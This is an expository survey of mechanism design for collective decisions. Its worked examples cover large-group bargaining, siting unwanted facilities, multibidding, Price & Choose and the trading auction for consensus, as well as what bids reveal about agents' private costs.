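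Suppose a change is worth 1 to three quarters of the people and −1 to the rest, and only each person knows which group they belong to. Among 100 people, the change is worth about 50 in total. The losers agree to it only if each is compensated by at least 1, and that money has to come from the gainers. A gainer who pretends to be a loser gets both the change and the compensation, worth at least 2 together, while an honest gainer gets at most 1. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if pretending at least halves the chance that the change goes ahead.

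But one report changes the outcome only if the number of other people who report a loss is exactly at the tipping point, and among 99 other people no single number has a probability above about 9%. So a false report can lower the chance of a yes by at most about 9 percentage points. If it must also halve that chance, the original chance was at most about 18%. With 10,000 people, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 1.8%, although the change is then worth about 5,000.

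A trader who exaggerates in a market risks its own trade, whereas somebody who exaggerates in the group decision risks a project that the others also want, and that risk becomes negligible as the group grows. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the result to groups in which neighbours have similar valuations, provided that the mechanism treats everyone alike. In their worked example, the probability of a yes falls at least as fast as 1/√n, as it does in the calculation above. They cite American oil fields as an example, where landowners and firms generally agreed that running each field as a single unit would be efficient. In 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely unified. This fits the theory, but Lehrer and Neeman also discuss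 the possibility that a powerful minority could have blocked agreement.

The result depends on the group having no outside money to draw on, everyone having a veto, and an agent's valuation revealing almost nothing about the group as a whole. If everybody gains or loses together, the mechanism can easily enforce honesty by comparing reports and fining people when their reports disagree. If nobody has a veto, a large group can decide by what it knows about the average valuation, and it will almost always be right. According to Lehrer and Neeman, the group can't direct compensation to the people who lose, because everyone would claim to be one of them.

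A veto also requires a status quo to fall back on. The example of the four aircraft has none, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to the town deciding whether to build a bridge.

### Choosing a set of projects for everyone

Some lists of options are too long to search. A council that can fund 10 of 50 proposals has about 10 billion choices. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, call this the combinatorial public project problem, which is to choose k out of m items for everyone so that the total value is as high as possible. In the corresponding auction, each item goes to at most one bidder.

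If the planner knows the valuations, a quick method is to add one item at a time, always the one that raises the total most. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible total, as long as an extra item is worth less to an agent the more items the agent already has. Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that mechanisms that are both truthful and quick to compute do far worse. According to Lucier and colleagues' summary of the result, such mechanisms can't guarantee more than roughly 1/√m of the best total without randomisation, where m is the number of items. With 10,000 items, that is about 1%. The proof relies on standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

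The Clarke tax fails here because honesty is each agent's best strategy only if the mechanism finds the best option. For example, suppose that two agents choose two of three projects, X, Y and Z, and each cares only about its favourite among those chosen. Agent 1 values X at 3 and Y at 4, and agent 2 values X at 3 and Z at 4. The best pair is Y and Z, worth 8. The quick method starts with X, which is worth 6 on its own, then adds Y (if it breaks ties alphabetically), for a total of 7. Agent 2 gets 3 and owes no tax. If agent 2 claims that X is worth nothing to it, the method picks Y and Z, and agent 2 gets 4 and still owes no tax.

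This lie helps the group, but reports are unreliable when a mechanism rewards lying. One remedy is to shorten the list of options before anyone reports and then find the exact best option on the short list. This restores the proof that people do best by reporting honestly, but the short list may not contain any good options. Buchfuhrer shows that, in both auctions and public projects, mechanisms of this kind give poor guarantees compared with fast methods that aren't designed to encourage honesty.

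The two problems can differ in difficulty when valuations don't quite show diminishing returns, in which an extra item is worth less the more items an agent already has. *Inapproximability of combinatorial public projects* (Schapira and Singer, 2008) shows that even a slight relaxation of this assumption makes it hard to get within any constant factor of the best set of projects, which isn't true of similar auctions. This difficulty doesn't matter for short lists of outcomes, because a computer can easily check all 24 landing orders of four aircraft, or even the 3.6 million orders of ten.

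### Siting an unwanted facility

Siting a waste plant falls between an auction and a shared project, because only one town hosts the plant but all the towns benefit from having it in the region. *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick, 1985) uses an example with three towns, each with one possible site. The values below are relative to having no plant.

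| | Site in town 1 | Site in town 2 | Site in town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | −8 | 4 | 4 |
| Town 2 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| Town 3 | 7 | 7 | −8 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Town 2 is the efficient site. Under the Clarke tax, towns 1 and 3 each pay 9 for keeping the plant away, and town 2 receives nothing for hosting it. The towns end up with −5, −5 and −2, so all three would have been better off without the plant.

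Kunreuther and colleagues propose an auction in which each town names the sum it wants for hosting the plant. The lowest bidder hosts it and receives its bid. Each other town pays its own bid divided by the number of other towns, which is half its bid in this example. A town that asks for a lot is less likely to host the plant, but pays more if another town does.

A cautious town that knows nothing about the others can choose the bid that makes its worst case as good as possible. Town 1 bids 8, because it then ends up with 0 whether it hosts the plant (−8 + 8) or not (4 − 4). By the same reasoning, town 2 bids 6 and town 3 bids 10. Town 2 hosts the plant and receives 6, while town 1 pays 4 and town 3 pays 5. The towns end up with 0, 1 and 2, and the payments leave a surplus of 3.

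Nobody is worse off than they would be without the plant, and the efficient site wins. But the auction isn't truthful, since town 2 asks for 6 when its cost is 5. If the towns knew each other's valuations, town 2 could ask for just under 8. A town may also decline to be a candidate if its cautious bid could leave it worse off than the status quo.

The auction works with one number per town because the towns don't care which other town gets the plant. According to Veszteg's *Multibidding Game under Uncertainty* (2004), Kunreuther and Kleindorfer proved in 1986 that cautious bidding leads to an efficient outcome under this condition. If smoke from town 2 drifts into town 3, a plant in town 2 might be worth only 3 to town 3. Town 1 is now the best site, with a total of 3 compared with 2 for town 2. Town 3's cautious bid falls from 10 to about 7.3, but town 2's bid of 6 is still the lowest, so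 town 2 gets the plant.

When the harm from a hazardous facility crosses borders, each town has a private cost for every possible site, just as each aircraft has one for every landing order. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* gives conditions under which a mechanism can be efficient, balance its budget, leave no town worse off and make it in each town's interest to report its costs honestly. These conditions hold under reasonable assumptions, but the compensation they require often conflicts with common views of what a town should receive for environmental damage.

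### Making a single choice more divisible

Divisible goods are easier to deal with, so designers have looked for ways to divide a joint outcome. A lottery divides it into probabilities, and two agents who can't agree on an option may be able to agree on a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of the other. But a lottery's expected total value is an average over the options, so it is never higher than that of the best option. After the draw, the group still has one outcome, with the same losers as if it had chosen that outcome directly. Lotteries don't solve the problem of large groups either, because Lehrer and Neeman's proof covers any degree of change from none to all, as well as mechanisms that decide by chance.

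Lotteries can make a procedure fairer, though. In a variant of the siting auction, Kunreuther and colleagues draw one town at random after the first round of bids and publish its bid. The other towns may then bid again, but what they pay if they don't host the plant depends on their first bid. A poor town can bid very little at first, so that its bill stays small, and raise its bid later to avoid hosting the plant. However, the payments cover the compensation only on average and may fall short in a given case. The poor town also risks being drawn and having to stand by its low bid.

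A side payment divides the benefits of an outcome instead of the outcome itself. This works well for a few agents who are used to trading, but the calculation for 100 people already allowed side payments, and the change still rarely went ahead. Some people also refuse money on principle. Kunreuther and colleagues report that environmental groups fighting a $1.6 billion power station on the Laramie River in Wyoming turned down $15 million because it looked like a bribe. They later settled for a trust fund of half that size, which could only be spent on protecting a stretch of river used by migrating birds.

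Groups that make many decisions can link them. Suppose two people choose a film every week and always disagree. Each week, a person's preferred film is worth either 1 or 3 more to them than the other film, with equal probability. Without payments, both would always claim 3, so they might as well toss a coin, for an average combined gain of 2 a week. If they knew who cared more each week, they could choose that person's film and average 2.5.

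Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, get close to this by rationing claims. Over 100 weeks, each person must claim a strong preference exactly 50 times, because that is how often they are expected to have one. A person who wastes a strong claim on a film they hardly care about won't have it when they need it, so their best strategy is to be as honest as the ration allows. The meeting scheduler's convenience points ration claims in a similar way.

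Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the losses from hidden preferences become negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. Their mechanism needs no money, doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's, and is safe against groups of agents who cooperate. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original paper's definition of approximate honesty by loosening a bound. The theorem then holds, and the share of false reports still shrinks to zero.

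The ration rarely fits exactly. Someone might feel strongly in 55 of the 100 weeks and have to understate five of those preferences. The typical mismatch is about 5 weeks in 100 but only 50 in 10,000, so linking works best over long series. For two people bargaining over many identical trades, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a mechanism whose losses shrink exponentially instead of polynomially with the number of trades.

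The decisions must also be independent, and the designer has to know how often each preference should occur. A person who unexpectedly cares about every film gets no more strong claims than anyone else. A town deciding on its only bridge has no other decisions to link it to. Neither do four aircraft that meet once at a waypoint, but their airlines might, because their flights meet there every day.

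## Auctions that reach agreement through bids and side payments

Four aircraft that meet only once at a waypoint can't link that decision to others, but they can pay one another. The Clarke tax doesn't allow this, because its proceeds have to leave the group. Multibidding and the trading auction for consensus keep the money among the agents. By the Green–Laffont theorem, neither can be both efficient and truthful, so both rely on assumptions about how agents behave when honesty may not be their best strategy.

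### One round of bids

Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2002), in *Choosing Wisely*, proposed multibidding, an auction with a single round of sealed bids. Each agent bids on every option, and its bids must sum to zero, so it can back one option only by bidding against others. It also nominates one option. The option with the highest total bid wins, and nominated options take priority in a tie. Each agent then pays its own bid on the winner, or collects money if that bid was negative, and the agents share the total equally. If b_i(j) is agent i's bid on the winning option j, the agent's net payment is

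b_i(j) − (1/n) Σ_k b_k(j)

These payments sum to zero. In the two-agent example, option 1 costs the agents 10 and 7, and option 2 costs them 4 and 9. The bids might be as follows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 2 |

Option 2 wins. Agent 1 pays 3, agent 2 collects 1, and they split the remaining 2 equally. Agent 1 therefore pays agent 2 a net 2, which leaves final costs of 6 and 7.

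These are the safe bids, each equal to half the difference between the agent's costs for the two options. Agent 1's cost is at most 4 + 3 = 7 if option 2 wins and at most 10 − 3 = 7 if option 1 wins, because its share of the winning total can't be negative. This limit is the average of its costs for the two options. Agent 2's cost is likewise at most 8, whichever option wins. With more than two options, the safe bid on each is its value to the agent minus the agent's average value over all the options.

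An agent that knows the others' valuations can do better. If agent 2 makes its safe bid, agent 1 needs to bid only slightly more than 1 on option 2, and its final cost falls to about 5. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein assume that the agents know one another's valuations but whoever runs the auction does not. They prove that every Nash equilibrium, a set of bids in which no agent would gain by changing its own, selects an efficient option.

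In equilibrium, all options have the same total bid. If one option had a lower total than the leading options, an agent could move a tiny amount of its bid from the leading options to that one. The same option would still win, and the agent would pay less. Since everyone's bids sum to zero, the equal totals must be zero.

When all options tie at zero, any agent can make any option win by adding a tiny amount to its bid on that option. In equilibrium, no agent gains by doing this, so each agent's value for the winner minus its bid on the winner is at least its value for any other option minus its bid on that option. The bids on every option total zero, so they cancel when these comparisons are added over all agents, and the winner's total value is at least as high as any other option's.

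Because of the tie, every agent in multibidding can change the outcome alone. This avoids a problem in the sealed bidding studied by Lucier and colleagues, where four agents could be stuck with a poor option because none of them could make the better one win alone. *Smooth Multibidding Mechanisms* (Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou, 2011) adds that the outcomes remain efficient even if groups of agents can change their bids together.

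The equilibrium determines which option wins but not how much the agents pay. Any division of the gains is possible as long as each agent does at least as well as it would on average from an option drawn at random. *In whose backyard?* (Pérez Castrillo and Wettstein, 2006) presents this minimum as an attraction of the auction. In the example, agent 1's final cost can be at most 7 and agent 2's at most 8, so agent 1 can pay anything from 1 to 3. Agents who expect different payments may fail to reach any equilibrium.

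Without the nominations, an equilibrium usually does not exist. Suppose agent 1 bids 2 on option 2, agent 2 bids 2 on option 1, and a coin toss breaks the tie. Both agents now prefer option 2, which would leave them with costs of 6 and 7, against 8 and 9 for option 1. Each would add a small amount to its bid on option 2 to avoid the coin toss, but any smaller addition would work just as well, so no best bid exists. Ehlers (2005), in another paper titled *Choosing Wisely*, proved that without nominations an equilibrium exists only under narrow conditions.

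Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou remove both problems by adding a little randomness. In their smooth version, each option's score is a small fixed weight, plus its total bid if that is positive, and its probability of winning is proportional to its score. The auction then has a unique equilibrium outcome, in which the agents share the gains equally. In the example, agent 1 pays 2 whenever option 2 wins. Option 1 still wins about 5% of the time with a fixed weight of 0.01, and about 0.5% of the time with a weight of 0.0001. The designer can make this error as small as desired but can't remove it. This version also assumes that the agents know one another's valuations.

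### Multibidding when valuations are private

Veszteg studied the case where agents know only their own valuations. In his model, the group chooses between two options, and everyone knows the probability distribution that the agents' preferences are drawn from.

Suppose each agent thinks that the other's preference is equally likely to be anything from 10 in favour of option 1 to 10 in favour of option 2. The best bid is then a third of the agent's own preference, which is less than the safe bid of half. A higher bid would make its preferred option more likely to win, but the agent would pay more for it. Agent 1 bids 2 on option 2, and agent 2 bids two thirds on option 1. Option 2 wins, agent 1 pays a net 1.33, and the final costs are 5.33 and 7.67.

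The outcome is efficient even though neither agent's bid reveals their full preference. Both agents shade their bids by the same rule, so when they disagree, the one with the stronger preference bids more. This holds for any distribution of preferences that treats the two options symmetrically.

With three agents, shading can cause mistakes. Suppose two agents prefer option 1 by 3 each and the third prefers option 2 by 6.1. Option 2 is efficient, but it wins only if the third agent bids more than twice what each of the others bids. Veszteg proved that with more than two agents, the auction always picks the efficient option only if bids are proportional to preferences, and the best bids usually aren't. But when all preferences in a range were equally likely, he calculated that the auction would choose efficiently in 98.6% of cases with three agents and 99.6% with 20.

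The auction approaches efficiency as more agents join. In a large group, the sum of the others' bids varies so widely that all values near zero are about equally likely. Each agent then faces nearly the same problem as in the example with equally likely preferences, so its best bid is close to a fixed share of its preference. That share falls from a third with two agents towards a quarter as the group grows.

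This is consistent with Mailath and Postlewaite's finding that large groups rarely agree to worthwhile changes, because their result assumes that every member has a veto. In multibidding, no agent can block the decision by staying out. Abstaining has the same effect on the choice as bidding zero on everything, and the agent also gives up its share of the winning total, so it can't gain by abstaining.

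Veszteg's result for large groups also requires that preferences don't lean towards one option on average. If members are likely to favour the same option, inefficient choices can persist however large the group is. Two agents avoid this problem when they lean equally in opposite directions, as when each wants the same casino in its own city. Real bidders may also fail to calculate their best bids, but *Experimental Evidence on the Multibidding Mechanism* reports that people in the laboratory reached the efficient outcome in roughly three quarters of cases.

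### One agent sets the prices

One agent can also propose the payments and let another choose the outcome. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2024) gives the example of a divorcing couple who know each other's wishes well and an arbitrator who doesn't. One partner puts a price on every option, with prices that sum to zero. The other picks an option and pays its price to the first, or collects money from the first if the price is negative.

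If agent 1 sets the prices, it charges 1 for option 1 and −1 for option 2. Agent 2 then has a cost of 8 whichever it picks. Agent 1 would have a cost of 9 under option 1 and 5 under option 2, and it can lower the price of option 2 slightly if agent 2 hesitates. Echenique and Núñez proved that every equilibrium is efficient when agents plan ahead like this. With more agents, each sets prices for the next, the last agent picks the option, and each agent after the first pays the one before it.

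The agent that sets the prices keeps all the gains over a random draw. To share these gains, Echenique and Núñez let the agents bid for the right to go first. In the example, either agent would pay up to 1 for that right, which leads to the same final costs as the safe bids in multibidding.

In *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026) instead let the second agent reject the prices and pick any option without payment. Agent 2 could then have option 1 at a cost of 7, so agent 1 has to offer agent 2 a payment of 2 for option 2. The right to reject shifts the advantage to the agent that moves second. The table shows what agent 1 pays agent 2 for option 2 under each procedure.

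| Procedure | Payment | Agent 1's final cost | Agent 2's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multibidding with safe bids | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Price & Choose, agent 1 sets prices | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Price & Choose, agent 2 sets prices | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| With a right to reject, agent 1 sets prices | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| With a right to reject, agent 2 sets prices | 0 | 4 | 9 |

All five choose the efficient option, but only because the agent that sets the prices knows the other's costs. Suppose agent 1 knows only that agent 2's preference could be anything from 10 for option 1 to 10 for option 2. Under Price & Choose, agent 1 then does best by offering 1.5 for option 2 and charging 1.5 for option 1. Agent 2 picks option 2 only if it prefers option 1 by less than 3, but option 2 is efficient whenever that preference is less than 6. The group therefore makes the wrong choice 15% of the time, while under multibidding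 it would never do so. Veszteg describes a similar flaw in a cake-cutting procedure for dividing a partnership, in which one partner proposes and the other chooses.

Aghion and colleagues showed that small doubts about the other agent's valuations can add bad equilibria to many mechanisms that assume full information. Echenique and Núñez (2022), in an earlier version of *Price & Choose*, point out that the proof doesn't strictly cover their procedure, and they leave open whether such doubts would affect it.

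### How the trading auction works

The trading auction for consensus (TACo) replaces the single round of bids with many small pledges. An agent needs to know only its own costs and what a unit of the traded asset is worth to it, so it doesn't need to form beliefs about the other agents.

Agent i's private information consists of its cost C_ij for each option j and its value b_i for one unit of the asset. Everyone can see two tables with a row for each agent and a column for each option. In the pay matrix, P_ij is the number of units that agent i owes if option j wins. In the offer matrix, O_ij is the number it receives. Both tables start at zero, and agent i's profit from option j at the current offers is

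J_ij = b_i(O_ij − P_ij) − C_ij

The group also agrees on a trading unit d, a shrinking factor γ below 1 and a tolerance ε. The auction then runs as follows.

1. The agents take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent names the option with the highest profit for itself and broadcasts this choice to the others.
2. Everyone updates the tables. The agent's entry in the pay matrix for that option rises by n × d, and every agent's entry in the offer matrix for that option, including its own, rises by d. In effect, the agent promises d to each of the others if the option wins.
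3. If the same agent faces the same balance of offers and payments as on an earlier turn, the choices since then will repeat. When such a cycle appears, the group multiplies the trading unit by γ and starts a new record of past positions.
4. At each cycle, the group checks whether every agent's profits from the options named in the cycle differ by less than ε. If so, the auction stops.
5. The option that most agents currently name wins. Each agent pays P_ij − O_ij once, for the winning option only, and pledges to other options lapse.

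Anyone can detect a cycle from the public tables. The stopping test is harder to run publicly because it compares private profits. If the agents in a cycle all name the same option, they pass automatically. Otherwise, each agent would have to signal whether it passes, but Im and colleagues describe an auction in which agents broadcast only their choices.

### The example with asset values

In Im and colleagues' example, a unit of the asset is worth 0.8 to agent 1 and 1.2 to agent 2, and the trading unit is 1. The table shows each agent's profits at the start of its turn and the net amount agent 1 would owe for option 2 after the turn.

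| Turn | Agent | Profit from option 1 | Profit from option 2 | Names | Agent 1 owes for option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | −4 | Option 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −7 | −7.8 | Option 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −9.2 | −4.8 | Option 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −8.2 | −6.6 | Option 2 | 1 |

On turn 1, agent 1 names option 2 and promises agent 2 one unit if it is chosen. This raises agent 2's profit from option 2 to −7.8 from −9, but option 1 would still give it −7, so on turn 2 it names option 1. Agent 2 also pledges a payment to agent 1, which makes option 1 more attractive to agent 1 and less attractive to itself. On turn 3, agent 1 names option 2 again, which would now bring agent 2 two units. Agent 2 accepts option 2 on turn 4.

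Agent 2 also pledges to option 2 by naming it, which brings the balance back to one unit. On turn 5, agent 1 faces the same profits as on turn 3. The auction stops because the agents are in a cycle and both have named only option 2 since turn 3. Agent 1 pays agent 2 one unit.

The final costs are 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 for agent 1 and 9 − 1.2 = 7.8 for agent 2. Agent 2's cost is lower than the 9 it would bear under option 2 without payments, but higher than the 7 it would bear under option 1. The 1.2 it receives covers 60% of the 2 it loses by giving up option 1.

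### The same payment rule as multibidding

The trading auction settles its payments by the same formula as multibidding. Whenever an agent adds n × d to its own pledge on an option, every agent's offer for that option rises by d, which is an equal share of the pledge. Each agent's offer is therefore always the average of all the pledges to that option:

O_ij = (1/n) Σ_k P_kj

If option j wins, agent i's payment is

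P_ij − O_ij = P_ij − (1/n) Σ_k P_kj

This is the agent's own pledge minus an equal share of all pledges, as in multibidding with P_ij in place of b_i(j). It holds no matter how many times the trading unit shrinks. The payments sum to zero, so the Green–Laffont theorem applies here too.

Whenever the agents have pledged equal totals, their pledges can also be converted into equivalent multibidding bids. When the example ends, agent 1 has pledged nothing to option 1 and 4 units to option 2, while agent 2 has pledged 2 units to each. Subtracting each agent's average pledge of 2 from its pledges gives bids that sum to zero. Agent 1 bids (−2, 2), and agent 2 bids (0, 0), as if it were indifferent between the options. Multibidding with these bids also chooses option 2 and makes agent 1 pay one unit.

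In multibidding, an agent writes down its whole bid before seeing anyone else's, while in the trading auction, agents build their bids one pledge at a time and can respond to each other's pledges. This difference also affects what an observer can infer from the bids.

### Why the auction ends

Im and colleagues prove that the auction can't go on forever if agents always name their most profitable option. The proof starts from the sum of an agent's profits over all options. The sum falls by (n − 1) × d × b_i on the agent's own turn, because the agent promises d to each of the others. It rises by d × b_i on each of the other n − 1 turns in a round, so after a full round it is back where it started. In the example, agent 1's profits add up to −14 at the start, −14.8 after its first turn and −14 again after agent 2's.

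An agent's profit from an option falls only when the agent names that option, and it names only its most profitable one, which yields at least its average profit across the options. No profit can therefore fall far below that average. The sum of the agent's profits stays within fixed limits, so no profit can rise without limit. Profits change in steps of fixed size, so only a finite number of positions are possible, and the auction must eventually cycle back to an earlier position with the same agent to move.

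Within a cycle, every agent names each option equally often. If agent 1 named option 2 more often than the others did, it would owe more at the end of the cycle than at the start, and the position wouldn't repeat. Every option in the cycle is thus the best one for every agent at some point in it. This limits how far an agent's profits from these options can be apart. Im and colleagues show that the gap is at most

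(m + 1)(n − 1) × d × b_max

where m is the number of options and b_max is the highest value that any agent puts on a unit. The limit is proportional to the trading unit, which shrinks at every cycle. After enough cycles it falls below ε and the auction stops.

The proof also limits the number of steps that the auction can spend in cycles to

⌈log_γ(ε / ((m + 1)(n − 1) × d₀ × b_max))⌉ × n × ((m + 1)(n − 1))^(nm)

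where d₀ is the initial trading unit. The first factor is the number of cycles needed to shrink the unit far enough, and the rest is the greatest possible length of a cycle. For four aircraft and 24 landing orders, the longest possible cycle has about 4 × 75⁹⁶ steps, a number with more than 180 digits. The formula also leaves out the steps before the agents enter a cycle. It shows that the auction ends, but it is useless for predicting when, and in simulations of the same case the median was only 53 steps.

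### What agreement guarantees

When the auction stops, each agent is either naming the same option as the others or nearly indifferent between the options still in play. The group may still have missed the efficient option. For example, suppose a unit of the asset is worth 1 to each of two agents and the trading unit is 1. If agent 1 prefers option 1 by 0.1 and agent 2 prefers option 2 by 0.9, option 2 is efficient.

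Agent 1 names option 1, which promises agent 2 one unit. The unit is worth more to agent 2 than the 0.9 it would lose, so agent 2 also names option 1. Its pledge cancels agent 1's, which returns the agents to the starting position, and the auction stops on option 1. With smaller pledges, agent 2 would have held out for option 2, but the agents agreed before the trading unit shrank.

If all the agents name the same option in the final cycle, its total cost, measured in units of the asset, can exceed that of any other option by at most n(n − 1)d/2. To get this limit, add up the agents' comparisons, since each agent on its turn found the winning option at least as profitable as any alternative. The balances on an option always sum to zero, except that an agent who moves later in a round has already received new offers from those before it. With two agents and a trading unit of 1, the limit is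 one unit, and the loss in the example is 0.8. With four agents, the limit is six units.

A small trading unit therefore brings the auction close to the efficient option, as long as agents follow the rule and costs are counted in units of the asset. Counting costs this way favours agents who value the asset less. An agent that values a unit at 0.5 can promise twice as many units for the same cost as an agent that values it at 1, so its preferences have twice the weight. The group also has to choose d and ε in proportion to the costs, which are private. Im and colleagues warn that if the costs are small relative to d and ε, the size of the pledges can matter more than the agents' preferences.

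In a follow-up paper, *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025) write that the auction has no formal guarantee of efficiency and can't improve a poor list of options. In their extension, each agent proposes an option, and the agents run the trading auction on the proposals while a central authority applies a kind of tax to the trading. If any agents have promised more units than they hold, the authority makes them give more weight to a shared objective in their next proposals. The process repeats until no agent overspends.

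Im, Clarke and colleagues prove that this process ends, and they derive limits that link the strength of the tax to efficiency and speed. However, agents give up some privacy and autonomy. Their values for the asset stay private, but the authority prescribes the costs they use to make proposals, building them from operational data that it can observe or that participants share. Im, Clarke and colleagues also assume that agents are "self-interested but protocol-compliant", meaning they pursue their own interests only within the rules.

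### What an agent gains by holding out

An agent in the trading auction never states its costs, but it can misrepresent them by choosing as if they were different. Suppose agent 2 acts as if option 2 cost it 12 instead of 9. The first three turns are the same as before. On turn 4, agent 2 compares −8.2 for option 1 with 2.4 − 12 = −9.6 for option 2, and names option 1 again.

On turn 5, agent 1 compares −8.4 for option 1 with −5.6 for option 2, so it names option 2 and raises its promise to three units. On turn 6, agent 2 compares −9.4 with 3.6 − 12 = −8.4 and accepts option 2, which brings the balance back to two units. The position is the same as after turn 4, so the auction stops. Agent 2 receives two units instead of one, so its true cost is 9 − 2.4 = 6.6 instead of 7.8. Naming option 1 one more time gained it 1.2, the value it places on one unit.

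A larger exaggeration can bring in more, but it can also backfire.

| Cost of option 2 that agent 2 acts on | Winner | Payment | Agent 1's final cost | Agent 2's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (true) | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 1 unit | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 12 | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 2 units | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 14 | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 3 units | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 16 | Option 1 | Agent 2 pays 3 units | 7.6 | 10.6 |

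In the last row, agent 1 gives up before agent 2, because agent 2's repeated pledges have made option 1 the better deal for agent 1. Agent 2 then has to honour its pledges, and the group gets the less efficient option. Agent 2 doesn't know agent 1's costs, so it can't tell how much it can safely pledge. But it can watch agent 1's responses turn by turn, which a bidder in a single sealed round can't do.

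The proof that the auction ends still holds when an agent consistently exaggerates its costs, because the agent makes the same choices as an honest agent whose true costs were that high. For the same reason, nobody can detect the exaggeration. However, the limit on the efficiency loss now applies to the exaggerated costs.

Im and colleagues call the auction rational only in the sense that each agent makes its best response at each step, which leaves out agents who hold out for a better offer. That assumption may be reasonable for software that an authority has certified to follow the rule. But airlines that meet at the same waypoint every day would have the motive and the opportunity to learn how long their competitors hold out.

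Im and colleagues acknowledge that the order of turns also matters. If agent 2 goes first in the example and both agents follow the rule, agent 2 names option 1, agent 1 names option 2, and agent 2 accepts option 2 at once. The balance on option 2 is then zero, the position repeats the one after turn 1, and the auction stops. Option 2 still wins, but agent 1 pays nothing, and agent 2's cost is 9 instead of 7.8, a loss of a whole unit from going first. For repeated use, Im and colleagues suggest drawing the first agent at random or rotating the role. A smaller trading unit would also reduce the difference.

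Their claim of rationality also assumes participation, which leaves open whether an agent should join. The rules give some protection to an agent that follows them. On its turn, it names an option at least as good as its average over the whole list, and as long as the trading unit doesn't change, that average is no worse than at the start. After its own pledge, it can be worse off than that average by at most (n − 1) × d × b_i. Agent 2's final cost is therefore at most 8 + 1.2 = 9.2, compared with a firm limit of 8 under safe bidding in multibidding. If agent 2 stays out, agent 1 gets option 2 for free and agent 2 bears the full cost of 9, the same as if it joins and has to go first.

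## What an observer can learn from the bidding

Agents in the trading auction never announce their costs, but an observer can infer an inequality about those costs from each choice, because an agent that follows the rule chooses the option that leaves it best off at the public offers.

### What the choices give away

In the two-agent example, agent 1's costs for the two options differ by 6 and it values each unit of the asset at 0.8, so its preference for option 2 is worth 6/0.8 = 7.5 units. Agent 2's preference for option 1 is worth 2/1.2, or about 1.67 units. Neither agent announces these figures.

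On turn 2, agent 2 would receive one unit under option 2 and nothing under option 1. It names option 1, so it must value option 1 at least one unit more than option 2. On turn 3, agent 1 would pay one unit under option 2 and receive one under option 1. It names option 2, so it must value option 2 at least two units more than option 1. On turn 4, agent 2 would receive two units under option 2 and pay one under option 1. The three-unit difference is enough to make it switch to option 2.

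| Turn | Choice | What a listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 names option 2 | C₁₁ − C₁₂ ≥ 0 |
| 2 | Agent 2 names option 1 | (C₂₂ − C₂₁)/b₂ ≥ 1 |
| 3 | Agent 1 names option 2 | (C₁₁ − C₁₂)/b₁ ≥ 2 |
| 4 | Agent 2 names option 2 | (C₂₂ − C₂₁)/b₂ ≤ 3 |

After four turns, the listener knows that agent 2's preference is worth between 1 and 3 units and that agent 1's is worth at least 2. The interval for agent 2 is two trading units wide because each further round of disagreement raises the difference it faces by that much. With a trading unit of 0.1, agent 2 would give in on turn 18, and the listener would place its preference between 1.5 and 1.7. A smaller trading unit therefore makes the auction more efficient but also lets the listener estimate the preference of the agent that gives in more precisely.

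Hiding the choices would not protect agent 2's preference if the payment stayed visible. If agent 1 pays p and the trading unit is d, agent 2's preference must lie between 2p − d and 2p + d. With d = 1, a payment of 1 gives an interval of 1 to 3, which is what the choices reveal.

The listener learns only the ratio of an agent's cost difference to its value for a unit, so an agent with a cost difference of 20 that values a unit at 12 would make the same choices as agent 2. This does little to protect an agent's privacy if the asset has a market price from which rivals can guess its value. The inference assumes that agents follow the rule. If agent 2 acts as if option 2 cost it 12 instead of 9, the listener places agent 2's preference between 3 and 5, so bluffing also hides an agent's valuation.

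Bidders reveal more per turn when they have more options to choose from. An aircraft that names one of 24 landing orders reveals that it finds the other 23 no better. At the median of 53 steps in Im and colleagues' simulations, each aircraft reveals about 300 such comparisons, although many overlap. The aircraft would broadcast their choices over the same radio system that announces their positions, so anyone with a receiver could collect them.

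Gao and Tang recount a 2006 auction of American radio spectrum in which one bidder, SpectrumCo, estimated its rivals' budgets from their bids in the early rounds. By round 15, it could forecast that the smaller licences would sell at a steep discount, and it switched to them before the other major bidders did. It paid over $1.1 billion less than it would have at its competitors' average price.

### The winner's limit in a rising-price auction

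The listener learns much less about agent 1 than about agent 2. The same happens when a painting is sold to bidders who value it at 10, 8 and 5 by raising the price until only one is left. The other two drop out at 5 and 8, and nobody else learns that the winner would have paid 10. A sealed second-price auction gives the same winner and price, but the auctioneer sees all three bids.

Revealing bids can embarrass the auctioneer as well as the winner. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) cites a second-price auction of spectrum licences in New Zealand, which exposed the government to criticism by revealing how much the highest bidder had been willing to pay. It also cites a 2022 lawsuit alleging that Google used advertisers' past bids to set a separate minimum price for each of them.

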